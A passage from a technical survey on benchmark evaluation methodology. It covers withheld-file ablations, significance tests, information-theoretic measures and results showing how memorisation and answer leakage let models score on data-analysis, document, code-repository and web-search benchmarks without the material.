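which corresponds to a probability of about four in a million. An exact calculation, which is better when few results change, gives about three in a million for a split at least this uneven.

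This result shows only that the files help, which hardly anyone doubts. A benchmark can have a highly significant drop and still contain many questions that do not need their files, so it is more useful to test whether no-file accuracy exceeds the floor. If the model had guessed on all 100 questions, the chance of 40 or more correct answers would be about 0.0007. *TimeBlind* (2026), a benchmark of short videos, uses McNemar's test to compare models on the same 600 items and an exact binomial test, like the one above, to compare the best model with chance.

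The counts behind a McNemar test are also worth publishing. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested small models on questions about company filings, with and without their reasoning mode. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% when it used reasoning. It got 159 questions right only without reasoning and 88 right only with it. Nandula ran 23 such comparisons for each measure and applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each result when there are many tests. An audit with several models and several no-file conditions also needs such a correction.

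#### Why 34 correct answers are not 34 shortcuts

In the invented set, the model answered 34 questions correctly both with and without the file. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The guessing formula gave k = 60% with the file and 20% without it, so suppose the model can answer 20 questions without the file, needs the file for another 40 and cannot answer the last 40 either way. Whenever it does not know, it picks one of the four options at random.

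- The 20 questions it can answer without the file are right in both runs.
- The 40 that need the file are right with it, and about 10 of them are also right without it by luck.
- Of the 40 it cannot answer, guesses in both runs make about 2.5 right twice, 7.5 right only with the file, 7.5 right only without it and 22.5 wrong twice.

The expected totals are 32.5 right in both runs, 37.5 right only with the file, 7.5 right only without it and 22.5 wrong in both, close to the invented counts of 34, 36, 6 and 24. So 20 shortcuts and about a dozen lucky guesses would roughly account for the 34 questions right in both runs. Chance can also explain the 6 questions right only without the file, although a larger number might mean that the file had misled the model or broken its code.

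A tester cannot identify the 20 shortcuts from the table. Results from other models help, but those models can also guess correctly. Under the rule that Nie and colleagues use, a question passes if at least three of five models answer it correctly. If all the models guess independently, a four-option question will pass about 10% of the time and a two-option question 50% of the time, while a numerical question will almost never pass. A tester who deletes every question that passes will therefore lose some sound multiple-choice questions. Requiring all five models to be right reduces the rate for two-option questions to 3%, but the tester will then miss shortcuts that only the strongest models can use.

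#### Shared files, repeated runs and small benchmarks

The standard error above assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when several use the same file, as in DAEval. A model that has memorised a table may be able to answer every question about it, so a tester may learn little more from five questions about that table than from one.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For each file, the tester adds up d − d̄ over its questions and squares the total. The tester then adds up these squares, takes the square root, and divides by n to get the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was about three times the one from the simple formula (1.34 against 0.44). In the invented set, if every file had five questions and all five always had the same result, the standard error of the drop would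 rise from 5.8 to about 13 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 5 to 55 points.

Repeated runs make each question's score more precise, but they do not add questions. With three runs per condition, a question's score is its average over the three runs, and d is the difference between the averages for the two conditions. Treating three answers to each of 100 questions as 300 independent results would make the standard error too small, as would pooling the answers of five models in the same way. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, three runs reduce the variance of a score by 44%. More runs cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

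Because of this, small benchmarks cannot detect small effects. If 42% of questions change result between two conditions, as in the invented set, one run on 100 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 17 points. Detecting a drop of 6 points takes about 1,000 questions. This matters most in the series of no-file conditions, where removing the column names might lower accuracy by a few points on the 40 or 50 remaining questions.

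The retained share needs its own interval because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated estimates such as this one. In a bootstrap, the tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeping both results for each question, and recalculates the share. The tester repeats this several thousand times. If questions share files, the tester draws files instead, each with all its questions. For the invented set, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 13% to 54% around the retained share of 33%, which is too wide to distinguish a minor flaw from a serious one.

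### Measuring the file's contribution in bits

Accuracy records only whether an answer was right, so it misses changes in how likely the model was to give it. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.5 without the file and 0.9 with it. If that option is the model's first choice both times, accuracy does not change, even though the file removed most of the model's doubt. A measure from information theory captures the difference:

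information from the file = log₂ p(answer | question, file) − log₂ p(answer | question)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and one bit is a doubling of p. If the file raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.85 bits. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 is a gain of only 0.03 bits. The result is negative when the file lowers p, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives −0.58 bits.

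The idea comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. Xu and colleagues count only the information that a given family of models, V, can use. They define it as the fall in the family's best achievable uncertainty about Y after it receives X:

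I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(correct answer) that any model in the family can reach. This definition suits data files because a model can use far more of the information in a large table when it can run code.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) extended the measure to single items and called it pointwise V-information. Its baseline is an empty input, so the model has only the general frequency of each answer. A withheld-file test has to use the question as the baseline, because a table gives no clue to the answer unless the model knows the question. The formula above is thus a pointwise version of conditional V-information, which *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced to measure what one input adds to another.

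Ethayarajh and colleagues applied their version to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with BERT, an early language model. The full input provided between 1.06 and 1.31 bits on average, depending on the correct label, and the hypothesis alone provided 0.55 to 0.59. The hypothesis alone therefore gave BERT about half of the usable information, while the premise alone gave it almost none. They also found that some of the items with the lowest values in another dataset had wrong labels, so a strongly negative value in a withheld-file test is a reason to check the answer key.

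Measuring in bits also avoids crediting a model for guessing the most common answer. If the input is irrelevant to the answer, V-information is zero however unevenly the answers are distributed, whereas accuracy can still be high. Scores in bits are still not comparable across answer formats, because a model that starts with equal probabilities can gain at most one bit on a two-option question and two bits on a four-option one.

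The measure is hard to use with agents. It needs the probability of the correct answer, which some commercial services do not provide. An agent may also reach the same answer through many different sequences of reasoning and code, so the answer's total probability cannot be read from a single output. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) simplified the problem by numbering the labels so that each answer was one token. This works for multiple choice but not for most numerical or free-text answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended text to future work.

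A tester can estimate the probabilities by running the agent many times, but the estimates are rough. If the agent is right in 18 of 20 runs with the file and 10 of 20 without, the formula again gives 0.85 bits, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. If the agent is never right without the file, the formula gives infinity unless the tester adds a small correction to the counts.

The strict definition also requires two trained models, one for each kind of input. A few hundred questions are too few to train them reliably, and training on the benchmark would teach them its regularities. Lu and colleagues avoided training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, but their values varied with the choice of examples. The correlation between values from different sets of examples averaged 0.55 and was below 0.3 in nearly a quarter of cases. They advise comparing values with one another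 instead of interpreting any single value. For now, bits are most useful as a supplement to accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with models whose probabilities the tester can read directly.

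## Results from data-analysis benchmarks

Nie and colleagues tested agents on three data-analysis benchmarks with the files withheld, as part of their work on DSGym, which they released in January 2026. Average accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, 86.8% on DAEval and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. They reported no such drop for DABstep. These are probably relative drops, in which case the agents kept more than half of their accuracy on QRData and DiscoveryBench without the files.

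### How the audit worked

The audit used five frontier models, which Nie and colleagues do not name in their text. The five probably come from the ten large models in DSGym's main comparison, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All ten came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be able to answer more of the questions without the files.

DSGym's standard agent uses CodeAct, the write-and-run loop described earlier, at temperature 0 and without web search. Before testing for shortcuts, Nie and colleagues checked the questions by hand and removed those with ambiguous options or faulty answer keys. This makes the drop in accuracy easier to interpret, because a wrong key lowers with-file accuracy even when the agent analyses the data correctly.

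Nie and colleagues leave out some details that could affect the size of the drop. They do not give the wording of the no-file prompt or the number of runs per question. They don't mention deleting the teaching datasets bundled with Python libraries, which may have given an agent a copy of a missing table. It is also unclear which part of DiscoveryBench they used (the tasks from real research, the synthetic tasks or both) and how they scored it. Their general rule for analysis questions is an exact match with a slight numerical tolerance, which would not work for a free-text hypothesis.

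### Relative drops or percentage points

Nie and colleagues do not specify whether a "40.5% drop" is relative or in percentage points, and they give the underlying accuracies only in a chart. Their other results suggest that the drops are relative. On the cleaned and filtered version of DAEval, the ten large models scored between 82% and 93% with the files. A drop of 86.8 percentage points would leave the best model with about 6% and would exceed the weakest model's score, but Nie and colleagues describe the no-file accuracy as substantial.

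Results from DiscoveryBench suggest the same conclusion. The best score in its 2024 paper was 24.5 out of 100, and an agent would have to score at least 44.4 with the data to lose 44.4 points without it.

The distinction matters most for QRData because its guessing floor is high. Large models scored up to 64% on QRData after filtering, which lowered every model's score, so it is reasonable to assume that strong models with the files would score 65–75% on the unfiltered questions. Nie and colleagues report no guessing floor in their text, so the table below uses the 23% worked out earlier from QRData's mix of formats.

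| Assumed with-file accuracy | No-file accuracy if the drop is relative | Above-floor accuracy retained | No-file accuracy if the drop is in points | Above-floor accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 38.7% | 37% | 24.5% | 4% |
| 70% | 41.7% | 40% | 29.5% | 14% |
| 75% | 44.6% | 42% | 34.5% | 22% |

If the drop were in percentage points and accuracy with the files were 65%, guessing could explain almost all of the accuracy without them. If the drop is relative, the agents kept well over a third of their above-floor accuracy in all three cases, which guessing cannot explain. The rest of this section treats the drops as relative.

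The figures have no error bars. For one model with a no-file accuracy of about 42% on QRData's 411 questions, sampling error alone would move the relative drop by roughly 7 points either way, and by more after accounting for questions that share tables. The gap between QRData and DAEval is far larger than that, but the four-point gap between QRData and DiscoveryBench is too small to show which benchmark depends more on its files.

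### How much the answer format explains

Without the files, the agents kept 59.5% of their accuracy on QRData and 13.2% on DAEval, a gap of 46 points. Lucky guesses should explain part of this gap, because about 60% of QRData's questions are multiple-choice, while DAEval asks for specific values. Subtracting the guessing floor reduces the QRData figure to 37–42% and hardly changes the DAEval figure, because DAEval's floor is close to zero. The gap shrinks to 24–28 points, so luck explains between two fifths and a half of the original gap, if the assumed accuracies are about right.

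DAEval questions are hard to answer correctly by luck because one question can require several values. Hu and colleagues asked experts to check that each question specified the type and range of every value. For example, one question is whether countries using different COVID-19 vaccines differ significantly in vaccinations per hundred people. A model could easily guess "yes" or "no", but it must also give the p-value to four decimal places, which is hard to guess.

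Nie and colleagues removed this question because its answer key contained only the word "no". A scoring program that checked only the key would have marked a random yes-or-no guess correct half the time. A faulty key can therefore raise the score that guessing earns, even on a question that looks almost impossible to guess.

Answer options also make incomplete knowledge more useful. Some QRData questions name two medical findings and ask whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. A model with some medical knowledge can often make a sensible choice without the patient data. That knowledge would help little if the question asked for the size of the effect.

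This advantage could explain the whole difference between the two benchmarks. Suppose with-file accuracy on QRData is 70% for both formats, and its numerical questions depend on their files as much as DAEval's questions do. No-file accuracy on the numerical questions would then be about 9%. To reach the overall no-file accuracy of 41.7%, the agents would have to answer 63% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the files, only 7 points below their accuracy with them.

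This is plausible because running code did not improve GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy in the earlier result. But other explanations fit the reported average equally well. Separate no-file scores for QRData's multiple-choice and numerical questions would show whether the numerical ones have shortcuts too.

The two benchmarks differ in more than format. A model is more likely to have seen a QRData question with its answer, because many of those questions come from published teaching material.

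DAEval's questions also include detailed instructions that can make a familiar figure the wrong answer. One question asks for the median age in a passenger table, apparently the Titanic list, as part of a cleaning procedure that deletes every row without a cabin number. The answer in the key is 36.0, the median after the deletion. Qwen3-Coder 480B, which had the file, calculated the median before deleting the rows and answered 28.0. A model that remembered the usual median age for the Titanic data would have given the same wrong answer.

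DiscoveryBench has no answer options, yet its score drops about as much as QRData's when the files are removed. Its usual scoring gives partial credit, so a model may score well by guessing the direction of an effect but not its size. The contrast with DAEval suggests that the size of the drop depends more on how precise an answer must be than on whether the benchmark offers options, although three benchmarks are too few to establish this.

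### Memorisation or a wider set of causes

In the paper, Nie and colleagues name contamination, pattern matching and prior knowledge as possible reasons for the answers given without files, but do not estimate how many answers come from each. They are more definite in a post for Together AI, a cloud-computing company where some of them work, writing that most models can answer without examining the data, "relying on information memorized during training". In the lay summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they stay closer to the paper and attribute such answers to memory or common patterns.

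The ablation supports the paper's broader wording because it shows that a model can reach an answer without the file, but not how it does so. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to say whether a variable named "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which it can do without having seen the dataset. If with-file accuracy on QRData is 70%, the guessing formula implies that about 17 of the 42 points of no-file accuracy are lucky guesses. To attribute the rest to memorisation, a tester would need evidence that the models could recall the datasets or the published results.

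### DiscoveryBench without its data in 2024

DiscoveryBench already had its own no-data test, the NoDataGuess baseline, which Majumder and colleagues ran with three models on the tasks from real research. The table compares the results with those of CodeGen, their simplest agent with access to the data. CodeGen writes all its code in one go, runs it and states a hypothesis based on the output. All scores are out of 100.

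| Model | CodeGen, with data | NoDataGuess | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 16.3 | 4.7 | 71% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.1 | 11.5 | 5% |

GPT-4o scored zero because it declined to guess. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusals that reflect genuine uncertainty from those that reflect caution learned late in training. They argue that encouraging a model can recover a correct answer when it refuses out of caution. A run that required GPT-4o to answer would have shown whether it could do as well as Llama-3.

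Llama-3 scored almost as well without the data as with them, but its scores with the data were low, ranging from 11.5 to 13.5 across three kinds of agent. One agent, DataVoyager, scored exactly the same as NoDataGuess. The small difference could mean that Llama-3 had memorised many of the published findings, or that it analysed the data too poorly to benefit much from them.

Results from a fourth agent, Reflexion, suggest that poor analysis was at least part of the reason. Reflexion could try up to three times and received its score after each attempt. With Llama-3 it reached 22.5, nearly double the no-data score. Measured against that result, the relative drop would be 49% instead of 5%. The comparison favors Reflexion, because NoDataGuess did not get feedback from the answer key. Still, it shows how strongly the drop depends on the quality of the analysis in the normal run.

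The average relative drop across the three models in the table is 59%, compared with 44.4% in the DSGym audit. The individual drops range from 5% to 100%, so a different choice of three models could have produced a very different average, and the two figures might not have looked this close.

Two tests of the same benchmark might disagree for several reasons, including how people report the result. A no-data score of 4.7 out of 100 is 29% of what the GPT-4 preview scored with the data, so the same result looks much smaller as a raw score than as a percentage. Someone who compares the raw NoDataGuess scores with DSGym's percentage drops could easily conclude that the problem had become much worse since 2024.

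The models have changed as well. Newer models have probably learned more published research, which raises their scores without the data and makes the drop smaller. They are probably also better at analysis, which raises their scores with the data and makes the drop larger.

The prompts may differ too. NoDataGuess explicitly instructs the model to guess, whereas DSGym's standard prompt instructs an agent to load and analyse the data. The tests on missing images showed that a model may answer differently when told that something is missing. An agent with a Python environment can also search for a copy of the data, which a model answering in a single step cannot do.

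The choice of tasks also affects no-file accuracy. NoDataGuess covered only tasks from real research, where a model might remember the published result. A model could not do this for the synthetic tasks, whose data a program generated, although it might still guess the answer from the wording. If the DSGym audit included synthetic tasks, part of its no-file accuracy must have come from something other than remembering published results.

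### Questions that contain their answers

DiscoveryBench's overall scores combine tasks that depend heavily on their data with tasks that barely do. In *GenoMAS*, Liu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a team of AI agents for genomics on DiscoveryBench's biology tasks. They divided 20 tasks into 9 whose questions already contained the answer and 11 that required discovery. A model that answered without analysing the data scored about 70 out of 100 on the first group and 1.5 on the second.

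The high score on the 9 tasks is a case of prompt leakage, which can easily arise because a DiscoveryBench question states every part of a finding but one. In an invented example, an author starts from the hypothesis that body size evolves faster in upland fish than in lowland fish, and writes the question "How does living in upland areas relate to the faster evolution of body size in fish?" A model only has to turn this question into a statement, which requires no memory of the study or knowledge of fish.

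The no-analysis score of 1.5 on the 11 discovery tasks gives little sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all the systems in this comparison used to write code, could recall the published findings behind those tasks. An average over all 20 tasks would obscure this. The no-analysis score would then be about 32, higher than the 29.4 that the full GenoMAS system scored on the discovery tasks with the data, which could wrongly suggest that the model knew much of the underlying biology. Eleven tasks are too few to show much about the rest of DiscoveryBench.

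The relative drop on the 11 tasks again depends on the system that had the data:

| System with data | Score with data | Relative drop to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | 29.4 | 95% |
| An agent that debugs its own code | 13.6 | 89% |
| DiscoveryBench's coding agent | 8.1 | 81% |

The no-analysis score is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from how well each system used the data. Even the weakest system had a much larger drop than the 44.4% in the DSGym audit. A mixture of tasks that leak their answers and tasks that need their data could produce that average, but Nie and colleagues do not report results for individual DiscoveryBench tasks, so this can't be checked.

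One earlier result does not fit this explanation well. In *DiscoveryBench*, the best agent without feedback scored 0% on biology, although repeating the question should have earned it many points if nearly half the tasks contained their answers. The agent may have reported the results of failed analyses instead of repeating the question. The judge may also have scored such answers more strictly in 2024. Finding out would require scoring the old and new answers with the same judge.

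### Biology benchmarks with more demanding answers

Liu and colleagues also tested GenoTEX, a benchmark that depends much more on its data. The task in each of its 1,384 problems is to identify the genes associated with a trait, such as a disease, in real patient data. Most problems also require the analyst to account for age, gender or another condition. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the named genes that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct genes that the system names).

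The GenoMAS paper tested how far knowledge from training would go by asking OpenAI's o3 to name the genes without the data. It also tested a version of GenoMAS in which o3 played every role. This version provides a fairer comparison than the full system, which combines models from three companies.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of genes | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
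| o3 without data | 15.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| o3 in every GenoMAS role, with data | 48.9% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Full GenoMAS, with data | 61.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |

o3's F1 score was 89% lower without the data than with it. When the score for random choice is subtracted, o3 retained about 10% of its performance. Its precision without the data was still some 22 times that of random choice, so it clearly had relevant knowledge. It knew some genes that researchers often link to a trait, but it could not tell which others would stand out in a particular group of patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training is not enough for these problems. That is reasonable for o3, though stronger models might recall more.

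Testing only weak agents can make a benchmark's data seem almost irrelevant, as happened with Llama-3 on DiscoveryBench. GenoTEX would have given the same impression if every agent tested had been as weak as Qwen 3 235B. When that model filled every role in GenoMAS, its code ran successfully on just 9% of the problems, so it scored only 6.5% with the data, barely above o3's score without the data.

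*BixBench* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 300 questions about analysing biological data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working as agents with access to the data, answered at most 17% of the questions correctly when they had to write their own answers. On a multiple-choice version they did no better than chance, so a similar score from recall alone would not show that the questions can be answered without the data.

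## Results from documents, code repositories and web search

Researchers have run similar tests on questions about regulations, Wikipedia articles, online discussions, software and the web. Without the material, models lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of their accuracy, a wider range than in data analysis.

### Financial regulation

MexRegQA has 192 questions in Spanish, most of them about Mexican financial regulation. A typical answer is a legal deadline or a sum of money. Each question comes with up to three short passages instead of a file. A search program picked the passages from official texts.

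Hu, Wang and Zhou first used AI agents to check whether the passages the program had found for 135 questions contained the answers. The passages had every fact needed for only 98 questions, some of the facts for 13 and none for 22. The other two questions were faulty. For nine of the 22 questions whose passages had none of the facts, at least one model still answered correctly from memory. Ordinary scoring would have counted those answers as successful use of the passages.

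On the 98 questions with complete evidence, ten models each answered 95 to 98 correctly with the passages and 16 to 36 without them. The relative drop in correct answers ranged from 63% for Kimi-K3 to 83% for gpt-oss-120b. Hu, Wang and Zhou do not report the score expected from guessing, but it should be close to zero for answers this specific.

The near-perfect scores with the passages may partly reflect how the 98 questions were chosen. The agents could see which questions earlier models had failed, so they may have been more likely to label the evidence for those questions as incomplete. No expert in regulation checked the labels. Any resulting bias could exaggerate the drop a little, but could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

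When the prompt had no passages, models could decline to answer, so the scores of 16 to 36 may understate how many questions they could have answered. As mentioned earlier, two models gained over ten points when they had to answer, but those gains were on a different group, the 56 questions for which the search program had found nothing. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, gained 10.7 points. A similar gain on the 98 questions would raise its score from 22% to about 33%, which would still leave a large drop.

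The choice of model makes a bigger difference. Without the passages, Claude Opus 5 answered 54 of the 98 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 65. Both ran inside an agent program with different instructions from the other ten models, so the comparison with those models is inexact. But Fable 5 answered all 98 correctly with the passages, so removing them lowered its score by only about 34% of that total.

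### Wikipedia and other documents

HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, such as where a particular film's director was born. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine models these questions without the passages and counted only exact matches with the answer key as correct.

| Benchmark | Year | Nine models without passages | GPT-4o without passages | GPT-4o with passages |
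|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2018 | 26–41% | 41% | 69% |
| 2WikiMQA | 2020 | 23–35% | 35% | 72% |
| MuSiQue | 2022 | 7–27% | 27% | Not reported |

Without the passages, GPT-4o kept 59% of its accuracy on HotpotQA and 49% on 2WikiMQA. Some of this is luck, because both sets include questions that ask the model to choose between two things, and Fang and colleagues do not report the score expected from guessing. Exact matching, however, lowers these percentages, because a model with the passage can copy its wording, while a model without it may give the right answer in different words and score nothing.

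Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower scores on MuSiQue. It is newer, so models may have seen less of it in training. Each of its questions also links simpler questions together, which ties it more closely to its passages. Since all three benchmarks use Wikipedia, the difference in age matters only if models learned the questions and not just the facts behind them. Three benchmarks are too few to tell which reason matters more.

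*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports much lower scores on MuSiQue and concludes that the models relied on the documents. Without them, every model scored close to zero. But most of the models replied "Unanswerable", which may account for part of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generally did answer and still scored close to zero, compared with 9% in the test by Fang and colleagues, so refusals don't explain the whole difference. The two tests may have used different questions from MuSiQue.

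*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of questions about document collections, limited refusals by telling six frontier models to guess. It separated correct answers to yes/no and two-option questions from correct names and values. The models scored above the 50% expected from luck on the yes/no and two-option questions, so they were not just guessing at random. The study counts correct names and values as memorisation, although the models could have produced some of them from prior knowledge.

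Whether a model can answer without the document also depends on the kind of fact requested. On questions about single long documents in *MGAL* (2026), average accuracy fell from 73% with the document to 31% without it. Without the document, the model still correctly gave 2030 as the target year for a set of malaria goals. But when asked how many obstacles a document named, it answered "many" instead of two.

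#### Rewriting the passages

Fang and colleagues also rewrote passages so that remembered answers would be wrong. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 to flag a question if it met any of three conditions:

- The model answered it correctly without the passages.
- The model answered a reworded version incorrectly.
- The model gave the original answer to a version that contradicted the original question.

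This flagged 61% of the questions in MuSiQue, 71% in HotpotQA and 81% in 2WikiMQA. For each flagged question, a model found the passages needed to answer it and rewrote them to support a different answer, in one example changing Dubai to Mars.

Most models scored lower on the rewritten benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop on HotpotQA, at 30%. Fang and colleagues attribute the drops to memorisation, but the evidence for this is mixed. A model can fail a reworded question for other reasons, and rewording sometimes raised scores. Phi-4 scored 17 points higher on the reworded 2WikiMQA questions.

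Rewriting also seems to have made the questions harder. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell less when Fang and colleagues changed the answers at random than when they chose strong contradictions. A remembered answer would be wrong in both versions, so memory alone does not explain the extra loss. Models may have had trouble accepting text as implausible as a city on Mars. Rewriting stops remembered answers from earning points, but the drop in accuracy does not reliably measure how many points they had earned before.

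### Online discussions

LongSocialBench has 1,462 four-option questions about 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Exchange. The median discussion is about 73,000 tokens long. One question is about a proposal to crowdfund a billboard criticising Apple. The model must count how many of the ten replies support the idea, object to it or change the subject, and the options differ only in these counts.

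*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with the full discussion and with parts of the input removed or shuffled. The last column uses the 25% guessing floor.

| Input | Average accuracy | Above-floor accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Full discussion | 43.9% | 100% |
| All comments in shuffled order | 40.4% | 81% |
| Question only | 38.0% | 69% |
| Title and opening post, no replies | 35.4% | 55% |
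| Options only | 31.5% | 34% |

The paper concludes that the wording of the questions is not enough to solve the benchmark and that its difficulty comes from the discussions. The first conclusion is sound, since human readers averaged 72.4% and no shortened input produced a score close to that. But the results give little evidence that the models reached 43.9% by reading the discussions, because removing the discussion lowered average accuracy by only 5.9 points, a relative drop of 13%.

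This comparison is imperfect because the shortened inputs were tested on only subsets of the questions, while the 43.9% covers all of them. If the models would have scored 50% on those subsets with the full discussion, they retained 52% of their above-floor accuracy, and if they would have scored 40%, they retained 87%. The true figure is probably not far from 69%, because Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues chose the subsets to represent the different skills and websites. On another such subset, of 510 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.1% with step-by-step reasoning, close to its 61.8% on the whole benchmark.

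The scoring may make the question-only result too high. Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues exclude responses without a clear choice of option, so a model that declines to answer because the discussion is missing loses no points. It is also unclear whether the question-only input included the options. They describe it as the question alone, but a model would need the options to choose a letter sensibly.

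An average over 18 models can also hide large differences between them. With the full discussion, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.0% and Llama-3.2-90B scored 35.6%. If both scored 38% from the question alone, Opus would keep 42% of its above-floor accuracy without the discussion, while Llama would score slightly higher without it than with it. The benchmark may therefore test how well the strongest models read the discussion, but test very little in the weakest. Question-only scores for each model would settle this.

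### Code repositories

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects on GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the project's code repository, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. A withheld-file ablation would ask for the change without providing the repository. The studies of this benchmark have instead measured what models can recall about the repository without being given it.

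*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the file that needed fixing, given only the text of the issue. The best model reached 76% accuracy. A random guess would almost always be wrong, but an issue can contain strong clues, such as the name of a faulty function, and general knowledge of a popular project would also help. Finding the right file is also only the first step in fixing a bug.

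In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for more detailed recall. They split each issue into pieces of information and revealed them one at a time, starting with the most general. The model saw no code, only the task's ID and the pieces revealed so far. After each round, human experts looked for correct details that were not in the prompt. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled specific lines of the fix or information about the tests.

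The 18% is stronger evidence of memorisation than the 65%, which includes tasks where the model named only the affected file or function. An experienced developer could sometimes work that out from part of an issue. Chen and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on issues too new for the models to have seen. That would have shown how often a model can work out such details without remembering them.

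They also reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug, all without changing what the code did. The table shows the share of tasks that three models solved.

| Model | Original | Renaming only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

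Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes, while rewording the issue had little or none. With all four changes, agents also took many more steps, over 80% of them spent exploring the repository. On one task from Django, a web framework, an agent found the same fix before and after the changes, but needed 217 actions instead of 37 after them.

Familiar names clearly helped the agents, but memory may not be the only reason. The renaming could turn Django's QuerySet into LedgerSuite, which would also be less helpful to someone who had never seen Django. As a check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes do not make tasks much harder in general, but a relative drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer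 solved tasks, which chance could easily hide.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Some tests also require details that the issue leaves out, so a model that remembers the fix has an advantage even with the repository available. Removing the repository would not reveal this advantage, because it raises the score models get with the repository. OpenAI also reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

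#### Developers' questions about a repository

Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Beyond Code Snippets*. Their benchmark, StackRepoQA, links 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to 134 Java projects. They tested two models from 2024 on 482 questions. Two AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the answer the asker had accepted.

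On questions related to the projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score rose slightly, from 6.54 without the repository to 6.95 with tools for searching it. GPT-4o's fell from 6.93 to about 5.2 with the tools, perhaps because the search returned irrelevant code. It's hard to say how much of these scores could come from guessing, since the study did not measure what the judges would give a plausible but uninformed answer.

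Alebachew and colleagues attribute much of the models' success without the repository to memorisation. Some answers repeated the accepted ones almost word for word. Scores were also lower on questions posted after a model's training data ended, falling from 6.59 to 5.44 for Claude and from 6.97 to 5.97 for GPT-4o. But the later questions may have been harder. Scores also fell with access to the repository, from 7.00 on earlier questions to 5.68 on later ones.

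Another of their arguments depends on which judge gave the score. Claude scored 6.11 when told to use only what it found in the repository, below its average of 6.54 without the repository. But this part of the study apparently used only one judge. If that judge was Claude, the comparable score without the repository was 5.88, so the repository helped.

Many of the questions may not need the repository. Alebachew and colleagues deliberately included ordinary questions about how to use a library, which a model can answer from general knowledge. One would expect a small drop on such questions even if the model had never seen them.

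### Web search

In tests of search agents, the withheld material is the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tested existing benchmarks with all tools removed and a prompt that told models to make their best guess. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without search and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, their scores were 28.5 and 49.4 points higher, so removing it cut them by 39% and 71%. Guessing alone should score near zero because the answers are short but specific.

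These scores use a generous measure, pass@4, which counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right. A model with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about 45%. MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt could be as low as 11% (44.5 ÷ 4) if it never answered the same question correctly twice. This may partly explain why Pang and colleagues found an average of only 1.5% for a group of smaller open-weight models on the same benchmark.

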